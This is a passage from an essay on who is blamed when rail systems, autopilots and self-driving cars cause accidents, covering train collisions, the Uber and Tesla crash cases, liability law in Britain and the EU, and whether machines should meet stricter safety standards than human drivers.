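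A more useful comparison is what railways did at places where nothing had crashed. By this measure, the largest reaction in the table followed a human mistake. After Chatsworth, Congress decided that a driver's attention was no longer enough protection on main lines across the country, including those whose drivers had never passed a red signal. Lawmakers generalized from one driver's lapse to all drivers, as Metro did when it treated one circuit's failure as evidence about all its circuits.

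Authorities also expanded automatic controls after other collisions like the one at Chatsworth. In 1987 an American freight driver who had been smoking marijuana ran through signals near Chase, Maryland, and caused a collision that killed 16 people. Regulators then required automatic speed control on freight locomotives using that busy route. In Britain, a driver passed a red signal at Southall in 1997 and seven people died. Regulations made two years later required equipment that stops trains at many red signals. Germany extended automatic braking after a 2011 collision at Hordorf, where a freight driver passed a red signal and ten people died.

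Railways respond to human error by giving people less power to cause another accident. This can be a harsh judgment on human drivers as a group, even if nobody loses a job. But the driver stays in the cab with a computer added, whereas the Washington Metro stopped using computers for their main task for years, so in this narrower sense the computer's role was reduced more than the driver's.

### Did computers' accidents go unpunished?

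The criminal cases against workers on duty all followed collisions blamed on people, which at first seems to support the idea that workers escape prosecution when a computer is blamed. The Bad Aibling signaller went to prison, and the Tempi stationmaster faces trial. The Chatsworth driver might well have been prosecuted too if he had lived, since the driver in the Chase collision pleaded guilty to manslaughter and went to prison. Nobody on duty was prosecuted after the collisions at Fort Totten and Joo Koon, which were blamed on computers.

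The Wenzhou collision was an exception, because the Chinese government blamed it largely on equipment but still punished dozens of people. Most were managers and officials, and many of the penalties were demotions or marks on their records.

In Washington, too, investigators found that people had contributed to the machine's failure. They identified the firm that built the modules, the managers who neglected the better test and the bodies that failed to supervise them. But they found no one whose act that afternoon had caused the crash. Responsibility was spread over several organizations and at least four years, which is harder for criminal courts to deal with than a single act by one person.

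Naquin and Kurtzberg found in an experiment that people held a train company less responsible for a technical failure than for a driver's error. The NTSB did nearly the opposite. Its statement of the cause at Chatsworth focuses on the driver and mentions the lack of automatic braking as a contributing factor, while its statement on the technical failure at Fort Totten is mostly about organizations. The NTSB's approach is closer to the finding by Hidalgo and colleagues that people hold an organization more responsible when it uses a machine. Investigators have a good reason for the difference, since tracing a machine's fault leads them directly to the people who designed, bought and tested it.

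If anyone escapes blame when a computer causes an accident, it is most likely to be the individual worker, and often rightly. The operator of the second train at Fort Totten, for example, had done nothing wrong.

### Why the comparison is weak

With only six collisions, the pattern in the table could easily be a coincidence, even before considering how the collisions differ. If two of the six led to the prosecution of a worker on duty and chance alone decided which two, both would be among the three collisions blamed on people one time in five (3 of the 15 possible pairs).

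The three collisions blamed on people killed 94, and the three blamed on equipment killed 49, 40 of them at Wenzhou. Prosecutors would have had little reason to seek a prison sentence over Joo Koon, where everyone survived, even if a signaller had caused it.

The countries also have different laws and politics. German and Greek prosecutors can charge an individual worker with negligent homicide, and do so after many fatal accidents. The Chinese government could punish officials without a trial and reopen a line without convincing an independent regulator. The managers of an American metro have to worry about lawsuits, federal investigators and local politicians. The quick reopening of the line at Wenzhou may reflect the Chinese government's wish to protect its high-speed program more than Chinese passengers' views of computers.

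Chatsworth and Fort Totten are the fairest pair to compare, because they happened in the same country, nine months apart, and the same agency investigated both. In both, the person at the controls of the moving passenger train died, and nobody was prosecuted. Both railways reopened quickly. Congress required more automation after the driver's mistake at Chatsworth, while Metro used less after the equipment failure at Fort Totten. But the railways had different options, since the main-line railway at Chatsworth had no automatic driving and could add the automatic braking it lacked, while Metro already had automatic braking and could go back to manual driving overnight.

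Novelty alone does not seem to explain a harsher response to machines. Washington's automatic system was more than 30 years old, and it was out of use for longer than any other system in the table. Still, people may be more patient with a technology they know, so novelty might have mattered at Joo Koon, where the software was new, and at Wenzhou, where the line had been open for less than two years.

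The most serious problem is sorting accidents into those caused by people and those caused by computers, because all eight collisions had causes of both kinds. Working equipment would have prevented the collision at Tempi, and better testing by people would have prevented the one at Fort Totten. At Clapham Junction in London, in 1988, 35 people died after a signal failed to turn red because a technician had left an old wire in place. The inquiry found that he had worked all but one day of the previous 13 weeks. One could classify the accident as a failure of the equipment, of the technician or of the managers who let him work such hours. British Rail paid a fine, and the technician was not prosecuted.

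If investigators called an accident "human error" only when someone on duty could be blamed, accidents with that label would lead to more punishment by definition. The 2026 collisions are a chance to see how investigators choose the label. The Spanish police had a person to question within hours, but it will take much longer to find out why LZB failed and why so little then prevented one controller's decision from leading to 69 deaths.

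## Who answers for the harm when a person supervises the machine

The person on duty often takes blame that belongs elsewhere, as Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Some philosophers worry instead that machines will cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Elish calls a human operator a "moral crumple zone" when the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

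One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed and a relief valve opened, but it jammed open and water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think there was too much water, so they turned off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

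Within two weeks of the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it mainly on human error. But the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly a plane that normally corrected their mistakes. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. At the most extreme angle, the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

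Elish thinks the rules for approving autopilots contribute to this pattern. Under American standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can count as having failed.

The operator isn't always blamed. In the 1980s, software faults caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish compares the cases and identifies conditions that make a moral crumple zone more likely. People tend to blame the operator soon after a well-publicized accident, before anyone has investigated, but the Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. Operators are also more likely to be blamed if they seem to have had a chance to step in. The Therac-25's operators couldn't tell that anything was wrong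 unless a patient complained of pain. Finally, operators are more likely to be blamed when the machine worked as designed, because it then has no obvious defect to blame.

The last condition fits Three Mile Island poorly, since a valve jammed. Elish also accepts that the Air France pilots should have had enough time and knowledge to recover, so some of the blame they received was accurate. Her examples show that early news coverage left out the designers and managers, but not how much blame the operators deserved, which depends on what each could have done. Experiments give her some support. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery found that people put most of the fault on a person who takes over from a machine, but divide it equally between the two when one person takes over from another.

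### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the opposite worry in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could have predicted and controlled it.
2. Some machines go on learning after they leave the factory, so neither their makers nor their operators can fully predict or control them.
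3. When such a machine does harm, it may therefore be unfair to blame its maker or its operator.
4. A machine is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
5. So for some of the harm that machines do, nobody is to blame.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that it could act unpredictably. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because fighting justly requires that someone can answer for such deaths.

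The usual reply is that designers, owners and managers can still be responsible, because they chose to build the machine, buy it or put it to work. This amounts to rejecting the first premise. If I let an untrained dog loose beside a playground, I can't predict which child it will bite, but I am to blame for taking the risk. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2015 that whether there is a responsibility gap depends on how people arrange to hold each other to account, not on the technology alone. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that automated cars pursue goals that people set, under people's supervision, so we should look for responsibility among those who supervise and update the cars.

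A defender of Sparrow can answer that blame for taking a risk is different from blame for a death. Suppose a company tests its car thoroughly, the car is ten times safer than a careful driver, and it then kills someone in a way no expert foresaw. Selling the car was reasonable, so nobody did anything wrong. I think this is a real gap in responsibility, but a familiar kind. Nobody is to blame when a signaller's stroke causes a collision either, and in both cases an insurer can compensate the victims.

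Compensation may not satisfy people, however. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher observed that people want to punish whoever caused a serious harm. As machines take over more work, they will cause more of the harm. The machines can't deserve punishment, and often their makers won't either, so people will have no proper target to punish. Danaher warned that they might look for a scapegoat, though he also thought this gap could give them a reason to question retribution itself.

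The operator is the most likely scapegoat, so a responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can occur in the same accident. Elish also writes that operators absorb responsibility when gaps arise.

Many apparent gaps in responsibility arise simply because dozens of people each contributed a little. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 called this the problem of many hands and used the Therac-25 as an example. Many people may be to blame in such cases, but finding them takes time and money. This can happen even when the machine doesn't learn or behave unpredictably. The people responsible for the Post Office's Horizon software avoided blame for years, although the software was neither intelligent nor autonomous.

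### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel. The table combines the timings in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) with some from *Blind Spot*, a short summary of the crash.

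| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 45 mph | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, and labels her at different times a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around her as if she were standing still | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent | Still looking down |
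| 1 | Slows gradually | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alerts the driver | Takes the wheel |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to recognize that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had turned off the software's emergency braking because it behaved erratically, and the Volvo's own emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. The design therefore relied on the safety driver in an emergency.

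An alert 0.2 seconds before impact is too late for a person to react, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road the whole time, and her phone was streaming a television show. A car braking at 7 meters per second squared needs about 29 meters to stop from 45 mph, plus another 30 meters if the driver takes a second and a half to react. So a driver who noticed Herzberg about three seconds before impact could have stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

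The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and called it "a typical effect of automation complacency". The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency. Uber's cameras recorded the drivers, but the company rarely checked the recordings. According to Fortune (2019), the unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, and it had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The NTSB also criticized Arizona's oversight of the tests and noted that Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk.

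Blame fell on Vasquez long before this report came out. According to Elish, Tempe's police chief told a newspaper soon after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault, but that he would not rule out charges against the driver. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019, a prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, the same year Uber sold its self-driving unit. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

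In terms of criminal punishment, this looks like a moral crumple zone, since the only person convicted was the one nearest the machine. It isn't a pure case, because Vasquez could have prevented the death by doing her job. There was also no responsibility gap, because a company should expect such software weaknesses in a test vehicle, and investigators could identify the decisions that had made them more dangerous. Prosecuting those decisions as a crime would have been harder than charging a driver who was on her phone.

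### Benavides v. Tesla

Because Uber settled, no jury had to divide the fault between the company and its driver. In August 2025, a Miami jury divided fault between Tesla and a driver in a case about Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the pretrial evidence. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound a warning.

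McGee admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that kind of road. The two sides disagreed about whether this also disabled the automatic braking. McGee said he knew driving safely was his responsibility, but he had also believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

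Tesla had a record of McGee's inattention. When a driver ignores repeated warnings, Autopilot switches off, which Tesla calls a strikeout. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Autopilot stayed off only until the driver put the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash. An expert for the victims testified that a longer suspension would probably have prevented the crash.

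The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, with Tesla owing a third, and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee had already settled with the victims. Insurance Journal (2026) called the verdict the first by a federal jury over a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the region, the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed Tesla in July. A case page kept by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending in August. The court has several options:

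| Possible result | Tesla would owe (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Verdict stands | 243 |
| Punitive damages cut to three times Tesla's share of the compensation | 170 |
| Punitive damages cut to the same amount as that share | 85 |
| No punitive damages | 43 |
| Tesla not liable | 0 |

The court could also order a new trial or reduce the compensation itself.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. Florida juries can find a design defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The victims' lawyers named three missing features: a restriction to suitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla replied that no car in 2019 had all three. That reply is good on braking but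 weaker on the other two features, because Cadillac's Super Cruise had offered both since 2017.

The more safety a company leads ordinary consumers to expect from a machine, the more it may owe when the machine falls short. Before McGee bought his car, Tesla had said in a video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. But there is no evidence that McGee saw the video, and Tesla argues that its manual and on-screen warnings clearly described the system's limits.

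The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues more broadly that if companies have to pay whenever a reckless driver misuses a new safety feature, they will stop offering such features and more people will die. This is a serious argument when companies can't foresee or limit the misuse. It's less convincing here, because Tesla's system had recorded the misuse 23 times and Tesla could have made the suspensions longer.

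The punitive damages are more doubtful. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury held the driver primarily responsible, but a company can bear a third of the fault for a death and still have behaved recklessly. Tesla argues more persuasively that a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on nearly identical evidence earlier in 2025, in *Tesla v. Banner*, and that federal courts have to follow Florida law on the question.

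Neither theory of blame describes this verdict well. The jury blamed the operator most, but not for the whole failure, and it had no trouble holding a company responsible.

### Negligence and product liability

The claims against McGee and Tesla belonged to different branches of law. A court usually judges a person's mistake by the rules of negligence, which require people to take reasonable care not to harm others. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution and

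B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the chance of harm without it and L the size of the loss. This is the same sum that shows when a machine is worth checking, except that L has to include the harm to everyone else. By this standard, looking at the road is nearly always worth the trouble. If the careless person was at work, the employer normally has to pay.

Someone injured by a machine can sue its maker for a defective product, usually without having to identify a careless engineer. This avoids much of the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning blame when many people contributed to the harm. In practice, product liability and negligence often overlap. To show that a safer design was reasonable, the victim's lawyers have to argue about costs and risks much as they would in a negligence case, and they need experts and company records to support the argument.

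In both imaginary railway accidents, an injured passenger could sue the railway, because it employs the signaller and chose the software. The accidents differ mainly in who else may face legal action, either the signaller through prosecution or the software company through a claim over its product.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the danger that a person in an automated car will take the blame for its driving. The government can authorize a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must answer to regulators for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself but is still responsible for matters such as insurance.

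If the car meets a situation it can't handle, it can signal the user-in-charge to take over. The immunity ends a set period after the signal. A period of 0.2 seconds would put that person in the same position as the Uber driver, so the Act requires the car to give them enough time to prepare to take control.

Compensation is simpler. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays the victims of an accident that the car caused while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for companies to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they must disclose.

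None of this would have protected Vasquez or McGee, because both were supposed to be watching the road, and a car that needs watching doesn't qualify as self-driving under the Act. The driver of such a car stays fully responsible, although research on complacency suggests that people find this arrangement the hardest to manage. The Act does restrict marketing that could make drivers think a car can drive itself when it can't.

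Most of the scheme has also not started, and on the government's timetable no driver has the immunity yet. In June 2025, the government said it would put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027 and allow small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has concentrated on compensation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985 that left it unclear whether software counted as a product. Under the new directive, software is a product, including AI systems, with an exception for free, open-source software developed outside any business. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by a later software update, or for failing to provide an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A company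 therefore can't escape liability just because its machine learned the dangerous behavior after the sale, which removes much of the responsibility gap for compensation.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume this if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. These rules are nearly the opposite of the English presumption that hurt the sub-postmasters, under which courts assumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

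In McGee's case in Florida, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensation. Under another rule in the directive, a manufacturer has to compensate the victim in full even if someone else, such as a careless driver, also contributed to the harm. It can then try to recover part of the money from that person. Blaming the operator would therefore save the company much less. However, European courts usually award far smaller sums than American juries, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

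Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. Older cars and signalling systems stay under the 1985 rules. The directive is also limited to claims against companies for defective products. The European Commission had proposed a companion law to help victims prove fault when an AI system harmed them, but withdrew it in 2025. Victims who want to show that a manager or an operator was careless still have to rely on each country's law.

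## Whether machines should be held to a stricter standard than people

Product liability and negligence law already hold machines and people to different standards, and whether they should is a moral question. If accidents that do the same damage deserve the same response unless they differ in some other way that matters, then anyone who wants a stricter standard for machines has to say what that difference is.

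People who want a stricter standard for machines have to say what kind of strictness they mean, because a good reason for one kind may be a poor reason for another. A regulator could refuse to approve a machine until it has far fewer accidents than people, or could ask for better proof of its safety. A court could make the manufacturer pay for an accident without proof of carelessness. A railway could shut down every copy of a machine after one accident.

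### How much safer people want machines to be

Peng Liu, whose experiments found harsher judgments of crashes caused by automation, also surveyed 499 people in China about acceptable traffic risks (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019, *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*). About half rated how acceptable they found a series of death rates in ordinary traffic, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The rest rated the same death rates in a future where cars drove themselves. The death rate that a given share of people would accept from self-driving cars was a quarter to a fifth of the rate that the same share would accept from ordinary traffic.

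Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, found a similar ratio in South Korea. As a check, they asked 120 young Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver, and compared their answers with those of another group, who had been asked about a taxi with an average human driver. The two groups found the risks equally acceptable, but the self-driving taxi caused more fear.

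The survey also shows why regulators shouldn't simply adopt the public's figures. Half of the Korean participants would accept human driving only if it killed no more than about one person in 100,000 a year. The actual rate was about 8.5 per 100,000, yet Koreans kept driving. People evidently tolerate more risk than they call acceptable, from human drivers as well as machines.

In *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), only 11% of the Americans surveyed said they would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. In a later experiment with 1,925 people, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human taxi driver to be safer than only 68%. These last two figures are rankings among drivers, so we can't compare them directly with Liu's ratio.

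People demand so much safety partly because they overrate their own driving. Participants in the later experiment put themselves at about the 73rd percentile for safe driving. Those who had first read that most people overrate themselves put themselves at about the 61st, and they also demanded less of human taxi drivers. But their demands on self-driving cars did not fall detectably, so people seem to want more from a machine for some reason other than how they rate their own driving.

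### What railways require of their computers

Railways already have very strict targets for electronic equipment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) says that a failure that could lead directly to an accident with many deaths should happen at most once in a billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The limit is once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) for a failure that could lead directly to an accident that would typically affect very few people but kill at least one.

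A single train would need more than 100,000 years to run for a billion hours. But 10,000 trains that each run for 5,000 hours a year together run 50 million hours a year, so they would have one such failure every 20 years at the stricter limit and five a year at the looser one.

UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), written by a group of signalling companies, applies the limit of 10⁻⁹ to the European Train Control System (ETCS), which monitors a train's speed and can brake it. The equipment on the train has to meet that limit, and so does the equipment beside the track. The same document assumes much less of drivers:

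| What the driver has to do | Assumed chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Carry out a simple action covered by training | 1 in 1,000 |
| Notice that ETCS is obviously misbehaving | 1 in 100 |
| Notice a less obvious problem that is clear to a driver paying normal attention | 1 in 10 |
| Act in a complex or pressing situation without training for it | 2 to 9 in 10 |

The figures for drivers are compromises between national views, not measurements. Still, the engineers allow for automation complacency in their calculations by assuming that drivers will miss one clear malfunction in ten.

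Equipment that protects passengers from other people's mistakes has to fail much less often than those people do, and a human guard with the same job would have to as well. The gap between one in 1,000 and one in a billion therefore doesn't show that railways are prejudiced against machines. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the first is per action and the second is per hour, and many of a driver's slips do no harm because something else, often ETCS, catches them.

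The right standard is less clear when a computer replaces the driver. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025) examined software for automated trains. The designers had assumed that the part driving the train could have the lowest safety rating, partly so that it would also work on semi-automatic trains. The safety analysts could not conclude that this rating was enough, even with independent equipment that stops a speeding train.

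Another approach is to measure how well human drivers perform and hold machines to that standard, as in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025). It lists distances at which people detect obstacles, from 106 to 320 meters for a child-sized target. A train braking from 100 km/h needs about 550 meters to stop. A machine could therefore detect obstacles as well as a human driver and still hit a child, so human performance is a low standard for this task.

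### One fault in every copy

The best argument for a stricter standard is that every copy of a program can have the same fault. Suppose 1,000 train drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident in a given year, independently of one another. On average they cause one accident a year. Now suppose that software drives all 1,000 trains, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single fault makes every train crash. The average is still 1,000 × 1/1,000, or one accident a year, but the accidents come very differently:

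| Accidents in a year | Chance with 1,000 drivers | Chance with shared software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| One | 36.8% | 0 |
| Two | 18.4% | 0 |
| Three or more | 8.0% | 0.1% (all 1,000 trains) |

The two railways have the same average number of accidents, but there are good reasons to prefer the one with drivers. Hospitals and rescue crews can cope with one crash but not with a thousand. Investigators would also learn much less from the software's record. Over 30 years the drivers would have about 30 accidents, and investigators would learn something from each. The software would have a 97% chance of no accidents, so its record would probably look the same as that of software with no fault.

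But a shared fault rarely strikes every copy at the same moment. Suppose it causes one crash at a time, and the railway stops all the trains after the fifth. The average then falls from one accident a year to 5 × 1/1,000, or 0.005, far below the drivers' average. Engineers can also correct every copy, whereas imprisoning one driver does little to keep the other 999 awake. Software with a shared fault may therefore be much safer than people, but it is more dangerous if the railway can't react in time.

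This justifies part of the intolerance version of the accident claim. A railway has good reason to suspend every train that may have the fault, and to try new software on a few trains before installing it on the rest. But once engineers have removed the fault, this reason for the suspension is gone, so it can't explain why a railway would keep automatic driving switched off for years after that.

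The Commission's regulation deals with shared faults separately. It defines a systematic fault as one inherent in a system's specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance, and requires companies to control such faults through the quality of their work. This is sensible because nobody can predict how often an undiscovered specification mistake will cause a crash.

### Deterrence, prediction and consent

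Courts can't deter a program by threatening it with prison, but this doesn't show that machines must have fewer accidents than people. A train driver may also be the first to die in a collision, while the programmer is safe in an office, yet the driver at Chatsworth was texting despite that danger. Threats work better against deliberate choices, such as drinking before a shift, but programs don't make such choices. Lawsuits and fines can still deter the company that makes the program, so the argument from deterrence is a reason to make companies pay for accidents.

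Machines also fail in ways that are hard to predict. Railways know that drivers get tired and can limit their hours, but nobody can write a rule against a failure that nobody has imagined. Testing helps less than one might hope. If a machine's rate of dangerous failure is λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without one is

chance of no failure = e^(−λt)

which falls to 5% when λt is about 3. To be 95% confident that a system meets the limit of 10⁻⁹, a railway would need about three billion hours without a dangerous failure. The 10,000 trains would take 60 years. Engineers therefore have to argue from the design, and they may overlook something.

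Some supposedly unpredictable failures were in fact predicted. Europe's Rail reports that an earlier project had identified safety problems in the specification for automated trains. The designers and safety experts hardly spoke to each other, and some of the problems remained in the next version. So it is reasonable to demand more evidence for a new machine than for a human driver, and a safety margin that starts wide and shrinks as the evidence grows.

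Another argument is that pedestrians, unlike patients in a drug trial, haven't agreed to take part in a company's experiment. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes an author of a book on autonomous vehicles who finds it odd that road tests continue after deaths that would have halted a drug trial. This comparison of deaths is weaker than it sounds, because patients die during many cancer trials and researchers mainly want to know whether more die with the drug than without it.

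Pedestrians and cyclists don't consent to the risk from self-driving cars, but they don't consent to the risk from human drivers either. If lack of consent were the main objection to self-driving cars, these groups should be especially hostile to them. According to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026), a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues found that pedestrians and cyclists viewed the cars more favorably than drivers did. Still, a company that profits from putting strangers at risk should publish its crash data and compensate the people it injures, even if its cars are safer than human drivers.

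Finally, engineers can improve machines in ways that nobody can improve people. Training can't halve a driver's reaction time, so it would be unfair to blame a driver for not reacting faster. But it is fair to blame a software company that could fix a known fault and doesn't. In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo announced a software recall after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses. It is fair to expect all its cars to stop doing this, and to raise the standard as the technology improves. But a machine that is already better than the drivers it would replace shouldn't be banned just because a better one may come later.

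### The cost of waiting

The simplest argument against a stricter standard is that a death caused by software is no worse than one caused by a drunk driver. If software causes fewer deaths than human drivers do, insisting on a human driver means accepting more deaths overall to avoid the ones caused by software.

Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff on betrayal aversion, an especially strong dislike of harm from something meant to protect us. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. If the harms are equally bad, they chose almost twice the risk. This aversion is understandable, but a regulator who acted on it would let more people get hurt.

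Shariff and colleagues also cite a 2017 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND estimated that allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Part of the gain would come from the cars' experience on the road.

Liu and his co-authors worry that such a policy could backfire, because crashes by barely safer cars might turn the public against the technology. A rough sum shows that this could matter a great deal. More than 39,000 people die on American roads in a year, according to a surgeon whom Schneier quotes. Suppose self-driving cars took over a tenth of the driving and a tenth of the deaths that go with it:

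| Deaths per mile compared with human drivers | Lives saved per year |
|---|---|
| 10% lower | 390 |
| 80% lower (five times as safe) | 3,120 |

Ten years of the barely safer cars would save 3,900 lives. If a public backlash then delayed the much safer cars by 15 months, about 3,900 more people would die, which would cancel the whole gain. The case for haste is therefore easily overturned when a machine is only slightly safer than people. It is much stronger when the machine is already five times as safe, because each year of waiting then means 3,120 more deaths.

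### How safe driverless cars are now

Waymo runs taxis without drivers in several American cities, and the newest crash comparison comes from the company itself. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below come from its published totals and percentages:

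| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Front-to-rear collision with an injury | 88 | 169 | 48% |

By these figures, Waymo's cars have about a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and about a nineteenth as many serious ones. That would satisfy even the people in Liu's surveys who wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe. Luck can't explain much of the gap in serious crashes. Even if Waymo's cars were lucky to have only three and would typically have had nine, the reduction would still be about 85%.

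Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it has to report its crashes to federal regulators and publishes the data, so outsiders can check its calculations. The choice of human drivers for the comparison is more open to dispute. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* objects to comparing a new robotaxi full of safety features with a population that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. Waymo acknowledges that nobody has the mileage data for a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers. The choice of drivers seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, since sober, attentive drivers would need to have about a nineteenth as many serious crashes as the average driver to match Waymo.

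The figures also exclude freeways, and the cities have little snow. We can't learn much from them about deaths alone, because at the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three people would have died over the distance Waymo's cars have driven.

A good record also does not rule out a rare fault shared by all the cars, as the example of the 1,000 trains shows. Waymo uses the comparison as a check after release and relies on a separate safety case to decide whether its software is safe enough. Regulators could let such cars replace human drivers now while limiting how quickly a new version of the software reaches the whole fleet.

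### Abbott's reasonable computer

The law could also encourage the use of safer machines by changing who pays for accidents. In *The Reasonable Computer*, Ryan Abbott (2018) objects that people usually pay for an injury only if they were negligent, while the supplier of a machine that causes the same injury is strictly liable, so it pays even if it took reasonable care. He thinks this discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines.

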